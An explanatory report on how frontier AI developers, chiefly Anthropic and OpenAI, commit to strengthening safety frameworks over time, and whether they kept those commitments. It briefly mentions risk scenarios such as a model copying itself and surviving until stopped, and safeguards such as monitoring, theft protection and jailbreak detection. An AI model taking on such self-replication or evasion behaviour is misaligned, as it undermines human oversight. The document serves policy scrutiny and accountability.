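# Duties to strengthen frontier AI safety frameworks over time, and whether developers have kept them

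## What is a forward-looking duty in an AI safety framework?

A forward-looking duty is a promise by an AI developer to add to or strengthen its safety framework by a set date or before its models reach a certain level of ability. A safety framework is a published document explaining how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Most of these documents come from frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with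 such a document.

### How an if-then commitment works

In most frameworks, the developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its ordinary precautions are no longer enough, and pairs it with safeguards against misuse or theft of the model, or harmful behaviour by it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them.

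Karnofsky gives the example of a model whose advice would give a novice a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting this advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

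It is harder to tell when the "if" condition has been met than to state it. Developers cannot run the real experiment, so they use easier substitutes, such as biology questions or trials that compare people using the model with people using a search engine. They also build in a safety margin. Nick Joseph, head of training at Anthropic, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2024 that the tests, which he described as yellow lines some way short of the red ones, have to turn positive before the company has trained a really dangerous model.

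The conditional form is also politically attractive. People who think dangerous AI is close and people who think it is decades away can accept the same rule, since the second group expects it to impose very little burden.

### The levels nobody can write yet

The idea that a framework must be strengthened over time goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published that September, when METR was still called ARC Evals. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* defined such a policy as one that specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until those measures improve. The aim was to keep protection ahead of danger at all times. METR wanted each policy to cover the limits, the protections, the testing, the developer's readiness to pause, and accountability,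 which included some assurance that changes to the policy itself would not be rushed or opaque.

A safety policy that covers AI abilities only up to a set limit is deliberately incomplete. METR accepted that some abilities would require protection far beyond anything achievable in 2023, and suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause for AI that could automate AI research or cause human extinction. Forward-looking duties cover the wide range of abilities between those a company can already handle and those that would force it to stop. Safeguards for abilities in this range may well be possible, but nobody has worked them out.

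Anthropic's first policy shows the gap plainly. Anthropic arranged its rules in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered early signs of dangerous ability, and Anthropic placed its own models of the time there. A model belonged in ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it could act autonomously at a low level. (The 2023 levels described models and safeguards together; since October 2024 they have described safeguards only.)

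Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined. It said they were too far from existing systems, and that proving such models safe might depend on unsolved research, such as reading a model's internal workings to show that it is unlikely to behave catastrophically. It promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. Joseph likewise said that nobody yet knew what the tests for a superintelligent model should be, so the company began with the nearer risks.

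Legislators face a similar problem, which Singer and colleagues (2026) call an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*. A government that acts too soon may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave society exposed. A forward-looking duty is one way to handle this dilemma. The developer commits to having a rule by a set point but leaves its content open.

### Why fix the deadline early?

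Suppose a company finishes a model that crosses a threshold for which it never wrote safeguards. The people who now write them know which measures the company already has, how long each further measure would take, and roughly what a week's delay would cost. Even if they are honest, they may still conclude that the existing measures seem about right. If they had written the safeguards a year earlier, they would have known much less about what those would cost and would have had less reason to weaken them.

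Joseph said there had been "a lot of commercial pressure" since ChatGPT. He also thought a framework could put that pressure to good use, because once it requires certain safeguards before a model can be released, the company needs the safety team's work in order to earn revenue from the model. This works only if the requirement is in place before the model exists.

The other reason to write standards early is that safeguards take time to build, and engineers cannot start building to a standard until someone has written it. Karnofsky imagined a company that expects a dangerous capability in a given number of years and works backwards from that date to decide how to staff its security and misuse teams. Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 measures in time would take intense research and engineering.

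One good objection is that early rules may be bad rules. Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and a company bound to one of those would spend its effort in the wrong place. A more basic objection is that companies may not keep to the deadline. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce returns. Karnofsky also did not expect voluntary promises to hold back a race towards large commercial opportunities.

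Given these objections, an early deadline probably won't make a company act against its interests. Publishing one still has a smaller benefit, because a company that doesn't keep to it has to miss it or delete it publicly, which leaves it with something to explain.

### Next-level, scheduled and open-ended duties

A next-level duty requires the developer to define the tests or safeguards for the next capability level before it reaches the current one. Anthropic's ASL-4 promise is the standard example. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, made a looser promise. If a model reaches one of its thresholds, G42 will update its framework to "define a more advanced threshold" with heavier safeguards. The update is due only after the model has the capability, and the clause sets no time limit and no consequence for failing to update. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)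 reproduces this clause beside a firmer one that requires G42 to pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary level of security.

A scheduled duty falls due on a date or at a fixed interval. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such finds. Anthropic describes its roadmap as non-binding, so the goal is a duty only in a loose sense. A date lets anyone see when a company is late. But a fixed date doesn't change with the pace of model improvement, so a safeguard can arrive on schedule and still come after the ability it was meant for.

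Some promises have neither a date nor a threshold. Naver, the South Korean internet company, wrote that its framework would be "continuously updated to keep up with changing environments". This is an open-ended duty to keep improving, so there is no particular day on which Naver could be in breach.

Review duties are easy to mistake for any of these. METR recorded in December 2025 that OpenAI had undertaken to "review and potentially update" its framework at least once a year, and Microsoft to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has similar wording. A company can satisfy a review duty without changing its framework, and a review can also lead to looser rules. Microsoft expected that scientific advances might make some existing requirements unnecessary, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, kept the right to raise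 its thresholds if evidence emerged that models beyond them were safe. Either change might be sensible, but outsiders can learn little from the number of revisions about whether a framework has become stronger.

A rule against weakening a framework protects only what is already in it. A company could obey such a rule for ten years without adding anything, and would then face a new danger with old safeguards. A company could also fully meet a next-level duty while weakening the level below, so an outsider has to check the two separately.

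### What makes a duty checkable

Imagine a developer that writes this in its framework:

> As our models become more capable, we will develop appropriate safeguards for higher levels of cyber risk.

It is hard to picture the evidence that would show a breach. Now suppose the same developer writes:

> Before any of our models, released or internal, reaches the Level 2 cyber threshold, we will publish the tests that define Level 3 and the safeguards that a Level 3 model requires. Those safeguards must be enough to stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing or misusing the model, and the text must be written so that an outside tester can confirm each of them. An independent auditor will publish a verdict on the text. We will not train any model that we expect to reach Level 2 until that verdict is favourable.

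The longer version supplies five things that the short one lacks.

| Element | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: when the duty falls due | "As our models become more capable" | Before any model reaches Level 2 |
| Deliverable: what the developer must produce | Safeguards of some kind | Published tests and safeguards for Level 3 |
| Standard: how good it must be | "Appropriate" | Enough to stop a well-funded criminal group, and open to outside confirmation |
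| Judge: who decides whether it is good enough | Nobody named, so the developer | An independent auditor |
| Consequence: what follows from failure | None | No training of models expected to reach Level 2 |

Even a precise duty leaves room for argument, mostly about its trigger. A promise to act before a model crosses a threshold depends on the developer being able to tell whether the model has crossed it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, several developers in 2025 either had new models trigger early-warning tests or could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold, and applied heavier safeguards as a precaution. In that situation, a next-level duty falls due only if its wording covers suspected crossings as well as established ones. Small differences in wording can change when a duty falls due. Anthropic's 2023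 announcement set the deadline for ASL-4 at reaching ASL-3, whereas its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2024, tied the deadline to going ahead with activities that require the ASL-3 standard.

It matters whether the deliverable is a description or a working safeguard. The invented duty requires only a description, which gives engineers something to build towards, but a company could meet it by publishing an excellent account of safeguards it does not have.

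The standard is the hardest element to write in advance because the capability it must address is still unknown. Specifying which attacker must be stopped, as in the example, at least avoids guessing which technique will work. A numerical standard would be better still, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

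The same report found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remained limited, in part because there were no standardised external audits and little public information. In practice, the developer usually judges its own compliance. For example, Anthropic's measure of success for its jailbreak goal was a report comparing the company's own findings with those of its bug bounty.

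The consequence METR proposed was a pause, and Anthropic accepted in 2023 that its safety levels implicitly required one if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. METR also described an exception: a developer might in some scenarios continue if it thought rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, provided it told its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy, now at version 3.4, as voluntary. Any penalty in that policy is self-imposed, and the company can remove it in the next version.

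## Did Anthropic define the next safety level before reaching the current one?

Anthropic partly defined the next level in advance. It published capability thresholds for the level above ASL-3 on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released its first model under ASL-3 protections. It did not publish the safeguards for that higher level, and in the same document it withdrew its promise to define each level in advance. Critics and the company disagreed about whether this broke the promise, partly because Anthropic had worded the promise in several ways.

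### What the 2023 pledge required

Anthropic's higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) cover systems that nobody has built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover germs that already exist. Anthropic compared its task to building an aeroplane while flying it, and made what it called iterative commitments. It would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, ASL-5 before it reached ASL-4, and so on.

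Anthropic worded this promise differently in different parts of version 1.0 of the policy, effective 19 September 2023, and summarised it in yet another way in its announcement the same day (Anthropic, 2023). Six weeks later, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, the company's chief executive listed the promise among the measures that ASL-3 would require (Amodei, 2023).

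| Where | Words | What Anthropic owed | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, outline of the approach | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | A definition of the level | On reaching ASL-3 |
| Policy, list of commitments | "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | Tests | Before training went on past the point where a model set off the ASL-3 tests |
| Policy, measures for ASL-3 | "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols" | Thresholds and tests | Before training went on past the same point |
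| Announcement | "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3", where "them" is the ASL-4 measures | Safeguards | Before reaching ASL-3 |
| Speech by Amodei | "rigorously defined by the time ASL-3 is reached" | A rigorous definition of the level | On reaching ASL-3 |

The list of commitments required Anthropic to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached the warning threshold in the ASL-3 tests, which was earlier than a release date. Without that definition, training had to stop. The tests also had a safety margin. Anthropic measured training in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. It planned to test at every fourfold increase and to set the warning threshold about sixfold below the level that concerned it. A model just under the threshold at one test could therefore increase fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be below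 that level.

The meaning of "define ASL-4" is less clear. In a footnote, Anthropic said it used "ASL-N" primarily for a set of safety measures, and that an "ASL-3 model" was shorthand for a model whose capabilities warranted the ASL-3 measures. On that reading, defining ASL-4 means writing down safety measures, which matches the announcement. But when Anthropic described the duty in detail, it mentioned only capabilities and tests.

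The rules for a positive test also support the narrower reading. If a test showed that a model was close to the next level of risk, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures (mainly security against theft) in place. This suggests that the ASL-4 measures were due only when a model came close to ASL-4. A defender of the company can say that the detailed text never required ASL-4 safeguards before ASL-3, and that the announcement overstated the promise. Someone who read only the announcement would still have expected ASL-4 safeguards before ASL-3.

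Version 1.0 also gives some idea of what defining a test involved. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was adding a feature to a well-known web framework. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, on a budget of about $1,000 a try, and passing half of the tasks set off the ASL-3 alarm. Anthropic called these tasks placeholders and expected to change them. It published no tests for biological weapons, but promised to share what was useful and safe with parties facing similar decisions. Outsiders could therefore inspect the autonomy tests but not the weapons tests, even though Anthropic counted ASL-3 as defined.

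Anthropic said the scheme was meant to ensure that there were always guardrails for its next model, without the company having to define every level at the outset. It also published an early guess at the criteria for ASL-4. A model might qualify if AI had become the main source of national security risk in a major area such as cyberattacks, if the model could copy itself and survive in the real world until people made a focused effort to stop it, or if its weights would massively boost a malicious AI programme.

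The guess also covered safeguards. Security would have to make stealing the model prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from many employees and from the model itself. Automated monitoring would cover all internal and external use of the model, and external auditors would check the measures. Anthropic warned that the guess was speculative and would probably look little like the final version, but it expected the security alone to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning".

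### Version 2.0 narrowed the promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards only and used two separate capability thresholds to determine which set a model needed. One threshold covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the other covered AI that could automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress.

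The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Instead of publishing a pass mark, it now had to use all its available evidence to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the risk required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This removed the basis for its 2023 promise to define tests one level ahead. Anthropic explained the change in the changelog at the end of the document but did not mention what it meant for ASL-4.

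Anthropic retained a narrower version of the pledge. It promised to add to the policy the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards, and wrote that it was already working on them. The update might not cover every risk, because the company would prioritize capabilities likely to appear early. Before deploying any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold, it would test that model against the "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds. It no longer promised to publish test protocols, and it gave no date for the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic also moved the deadline from training to deployment, which gave it more time.

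Version 2.0 also changed the trigger. Under the 2023 version, a model that could do half of the sample autonomy tasks would have counted as ASL-3, which would have brought forward the deadline for defining ASL-4. Anthropic now judged that such abilities did not warrant ASL-3 safeguards. It kept a version of the test, a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours, as a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing. It also promised to specify the safeguards for automated AI research more precisely once models reached that checkpoint, which was a limited form of the duty to define the next level.

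The demotion of the autonomy test supports the objection that early rules may be bad. Anthropic wrote an ASL-3 threshold in 2023, learned more, and decided within thirteen months that the threshold was too low. Outsiders could at least see what Anthropic had changed, because the original threshold was public.

### Version 2.1 added thresholds and dropped the pledge

On 31 March 2025 the promised thresholds arrived in version 2.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

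| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 deployment and security standards expected, with details left to "a future update" |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, plus a written case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
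| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute | ASL-4 security standard at least, with a similar written case expected |

These definitions are substantive, and one is numerical. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic estimated that each year between 2018 and 2024, computing power for frontier models grew 4.2-fold, better algorithms multiplied its effect by 2.8, and improvements after training added a further factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold growth a year. The threshold is two years of such growth in one year, or 35², which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold. The CBRN-4 definition is less exact. Anthropic provisionally defined it as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

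Despite its number, AI R&D-4 calls only for ASL-3 security and the written case, not ASL-4. In version 2.0, Anthropic had expected that a model able to automate a junior researcher's work would need security good enough to stop state-level thieves, especially if progress accelerated dramatically. After it split that threshold in two, it kept the expectation only for AI R&D-5. Of the new thresholds, only CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 point to ASL-4.

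Anthropic wrote very little about ASL-4 itself. The policy's glossary has entries for the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards but none for ASL-4. The policy mentions the aim of the ASL-4 security standard in a parenthesis, which is to protect model weights from theft by state-level adversaries. It doesn't describe the ASL-4 deployment standard, which would cover measures against misuse of a released model. In September 2023, when Anthropic thought it was too early to define ASL-4 safeguards, the policy still included a speculative sketch, which showed that the company was considering secure government-style facilities, automatic shutdown procedures and external audits. By the spring of 2025, with ASL-3 close, the policy contained less about ASL-4 safeguards than it had in 2023.

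In the changelog on the last page, Anthropic wrote, "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations". It said the old approach would add needless complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

A promise to reconsider is only a duty to review, but Anthropic made a firmer commitment in the body of the policy. While upgrading a model's safeguards, it would add any further thresholds for which the new safeguards would not be enough. It would describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it.

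Version 2.1 set the deadline for writing safeguards one level later than the 2023 announcement had. The announcement required Anthropic to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, while version 2.1 allowed it to write them at any time before a model reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, left the ASL-4 entries unchanged but narrowed ASL-3. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but the change loosened the standard for the current level in the same month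 that the standard first applied.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections later in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described them as tighter security against theft of the model's weights, classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs for dangerous weapons-related content, and better detection of jailbreaks. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that in internal tests the model had been better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

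Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". It had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it could not clearly rule this out. It ruled out a need for ASL-4.

The argument that Anthropic never "reached" ASL-3, and so no version of the pledge fell due, is weak. Since October 2024 an ASL had meant a set of safeguards, and the company was now applying the ASL-3 set. Its policy also required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. The argument is stronger under the detailed 2023 wording, where the trigger was a specific alarm. But Anthropic had abandoned those prespecified alarms by then, so nobody can say whether Claude Opus 4 would have set one off.

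The release date also doesn't show when the 2023 deadline would have fallen, since that deadline depended on training. A model released in May had probably been in training by 31 March. Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for a full round of testing, so parts of the testing may have begun soon after the company dropped the pledge, or even before. Anthropic could certainly foresee reaching ASL-3. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company was at ASL-2 but thought its models were starting to approach ASL-3.

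None of this proves that Anthropic removed the pledge in order to release the model. By March it had already written the thresholds, the hardest thing the detailed 2023 wording required it to produce, and publishing a description of its tests might not have taken much longer. The ASL-4 safeguards were the burdensome part, but the detailed wording arguably did not require them yet.

### Was the pledge broken?

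On the day of the release, Garrison Lovely, the freelance journalist who writes Obsolete, quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and observed that the policy then in force still did not define it. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, went further that day. He argued that Anthropic had trained a model that reached ASL-3 before the company could define ASL-4, had changed the policy so that it no longer had to, and had told almost nobody.

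An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the definition of an ASL. This is accurate, but Anthropic had also promised in that revision to add ASL-4 thresholds. Anthropic still had a duty to write something about the next level after the redefinition, and it did not withdraw the general pledge until March 2025.

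After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete included this reply but responded that Anthropic had originally promised detailed warning-sign evaluations as well as thresholds, and that the policy had no such evaluations.

An Anthropic employee replied to Samin that the charge was false, because the policy clearly specified CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 and the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release. The company had published the results in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Samin, who had remembered the pledge as being about thresholds rather than safeguards, apologised and withdrew the charge.

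The employee was right that Anthropic had not simply skipped the next level, but wrongly treated AI R&D-4 as an ASL-4 threshold. This mistake matters little for the testing. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher (AI R&D-4) is very unlikely to cause a dramatic acceleration of AI progress (AI R&D-5), so ruling out the first threshold in effect rules out the second. The mistake matters more for the safeguards, because a model that reached AI R&D-4 with ASL-3 already in place would have needed a written case about misaligned goals but no further protection against theft or misuse.

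Samin also conceded more in the withdrawal than the texts required. The September 2023 announcement had promised the ASL-4 measures, but Anthropic had not published them. The CBRN-4 threshold marked a point where current protections would no longer be enough, and Anthropic had not said what would replace them.

#### How openly did Anthropic remove it?

In the changelog of version 2.1, Anthropic listed the removal as one of two key changes and explained it. But in the summary on its website, which more people probably read, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates", listed the new thresholds, and announced the new commitment to re-evaluate them. It did not mention that this commitment replaced an older one.

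Obsolete later amended its article to acknowledge that a redline (a marked-up copy showing changes) discussed the removal and that the policy's web page linked to it. On that page, Anthropic lists a redline for version 2.2 but none for version 2.1. To see exactly what was removed in March, readers had to read to the end of the new document or compare it with the old one line by line.

Anthropic was much more forthcoming about smaller matters. In October 2024, it reported on the same web page that one round of evaluations under version 1.0 had finished three days late, that it had replaced some placeholder tasks without amending the policy, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It could also have said there that it no longer intended to keep its promise to define the next safety level in advance. The word "quietly" in Obsolete's headline is accurate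 for the web summary but a little too harsh for the changelog.

Lovely also asked what a commitment was worth if the company could reverse it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must propose a change. The board must then approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic had announced a similar process in 2023, so it was already clear that the pledge could change. But Anthropic had forecast that most updates would be incremental, such as adding a new level. Dropping the promise to add levels in advance is a different kind of update, even if the right people approved it.

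### Does Anthropic's reason hold up?

The company's reason has some merit. In 2023 it treated ASL-3 as a single level that a model reached through either dangerous knowledge or autonomy. But models improve unevenly. One might help a novice with a biological weapon long before it could do a researcher's job, and under version 2.1 the two abilities called for different combinations of safeguards. "Before we reach ASL-3" is a poor deadline if different abilities can trigger ASL-3 safeguards at different times, and requiring a company to define the next step for every ability at once would add complexity.

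But the purpose of the pledge was to have guardrails ready for the next model, and this does not require the thresholds to line up across subjects. Anthropic had just numbered them within each subject: CBRN-3 comes before CBRN-4, and AI R&D-4 before AI R&D-5. It could have kept the pledge in a form like this:

> Before any model reaches one threshold in a subject, we will publish the tests and safeguards for the next threshold in that subject.

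Such a rule would have covered the most important gap in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, so it would have had to set out the tests and safeguards for CBRN-4. The levels were untidy, which was a good reason to change the promise's wording, but that doesn't explain why the company gave up the advance preparation the promise required.

A better argument for the change is that an ASL-4 standard written in 2024 might have aged as badly as the autonomy threshold did. Yet Anthropic could have revised a provisional standard, and it had estimated in 2023 that ASL-4 security would take years to prepare. A footnote in version 2.1 refers to "our ASL-4 preparations", so some work was probably under way. Outsiders could not check how far it had got or what standard it was meant to meet.

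Secrecy is a fair concern for the tests, because a detailed public test for help with biological weapons could help an attacker. For that reason, Anthropic treats its list of worrying CBRN capabilities as sensitive and planned to share it only with organisations such as government AI safety institutes. This would excuse publishing only a brief summary and giving those institutes the full protocol. It is a weaker excuse for the missing safeguards, since Anthropic published a fairly full outline of its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, well before it needed them.

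The replacement duty applied almost at once. Anthropic upgraded its safeguards when it activated ASL-3 in May, so it had to review its whole list of thresholds again. Its page of policy updates doesn't mention such a review. The entry for that month concerns only the insiders, and the next entry dates from February 2026. Anthropic had revised the list in March, so it may well have reviewed it again and found nothing to add, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

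Anthropic never published the "future update" on ASL-4 standards. In the next version of its policy, in February 2026, it stopped setting out safeguards for future levels as fixed lists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in an appendix that the company had come to think such lists too rigid.

### What Anthropic delivered

The table gives the position when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

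| Element | What existed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Next threshold for CBRN weapons | CBRN-4, published 31 March 2025 | Delivered |
| Next threshold for AI research | AI R&D-5, published 31 March 2025 | Delivered |
| Next thresholds for cyberattacks and self-replication | Cyber abilities under "ongoing assessment"; only an early checkpoint for autonomy | Not delivered, though the pledge named no subjects |
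| Warning-sign tests | Tests run before release; no protocols set out in the policy beforehand | Partly delivered |
| ASL-4 security standard | The type of attacker to stop, with no measures | Partly delivered |
| ASL-4 deployment standard | Nothing | Not delivered |
| ASL-5 tests before training ASL-4 models | Nothing | Removed before it fell due |

Whether Anthropic kept its promise depends heavily on which text one applies. It did not do what it promised in the September 2023 announcement, because it had not written the ASL-4 measures when it reached ASL-3. It did about half of what the detailed commitments in version 1.0 required. It defined the capabilities but did not set out the tests in advance, and it may have defined the capabilities only after the relevant training had begun. Amodei's phrase "rigorously defined" fits AI R&D-5 reasonably well, CBRN-4 less well, and the ASL-4 standards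 not at all.

Anthropic kept its version 2.0 commitments to add ASL-4 thresholds and to test a model against them before deployment. Version 2.2, which was in force when Claude Opus 4 was released, did not yet require Anthropic to have ASL-4 safeguards, because by the company's own assessment no model had reached a threshold that required them.

So Anthropic did not breach the policy in force that day. It had used its own amendment process seven weeks earlier to cancel the general pledge, which would have required it to publish tests for ASL-4 and, on the broader reading, the safeguards as well, before it went past ASL-3.

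## Did OpenAI specify safeguards for its Critical level before its models reached it?

OpenAI did not write safeguards for its Critical level into its framework before a model reached that level. It first described them publicly on 7 August 2026, in its announcement that an unreleased model called Astra might already have Critical ability in cybersecurity. It added detail over the next four weeks, rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's rule was to stop development until it had specified the safeguards. It stopped part of the work, and its public documents do not make clear whether that satisfied the rule.

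### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, is dated 15 April. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. High capability significantly increases an existing risk, while Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

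| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
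| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The level also determines when safeguards must be in place. A High model needs security controls while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards against severe harm before release. A Critical model needs those safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A model that can break into well-defended systems is a danger inside the company too, and OpenAI listed its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

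### The rule for Critical capability

For cybersecurity, the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The rules for the other two abilities are almost identical.

OpenAI did not define a Critical standard in the document. An appendix gives examples of safeguards and lists required security practices, but only for High capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, noted when the new version appeared that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

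Unlike a next-level duty such as Anthropic's 2023 pledge, OpenAI's halt rule sets no deadline for writing the safeguards. OpenAI could leave the Critical safeguards unwritten indefinitely without breaking the rule, as long as no model reached that level. Once a model does, the default is to halt development until OpenAI specifies the safeguards.

One advantage of this rule is that nobody has to guess the right safeguards years ahead and risk setting standards that become outdated. The drawback is that staff may write the standard while a powerful model is already on hold. The requirement that a standard be "specified" is also easy to meet. A company could find that its model was Critical, approve a two-page standard the next day and resume training the day after, without publishing anything.

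In other passages, OpenAI went further and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical system during development, so the safeguards had to work as well as be described. It committed to start work on safeguards once a system looked likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. It also wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". That sentence comes closest to a duty to specify the next level's safeguards in advance, but it states an expectation and doesn't promise that the update will contain the missing safeguards.

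#### The earlier rule had a deadline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for scoring each model's risk on four levels, from Low to Critical, with and without safeguards. OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its score with safeguards was High or lower. If a model reached Critical without safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards in place "by the time we reach that risk level". Work that improved safety could continue.

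The 2023 document includes a hypothetical case close to what happened in 2026. Staff discover a better way to prompt a model and forecast that its successor will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops developing the successor until safeguards would reduce the risk to High. If OpenAI can find a qualified independent auditor, the auditor confirms this before development takes the model to Critical.

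The 2025 halt rule replaced this deadline. OpenAI listed twelve key changes in the new version but did not single this one out. The new version was stricter in one respect, because it made it easier for a model to count as Critical. In the 2023 version, a Critical model had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", or devise and carry out new attacks by itself. The 2025 version reduced "all software projects" to many well-defended critical systems.

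### Which version applied to Astra?

The April 2025 version was almost certainly in force, with its halt rule unchanged, when OpenAI rated Astra. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal obligations and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

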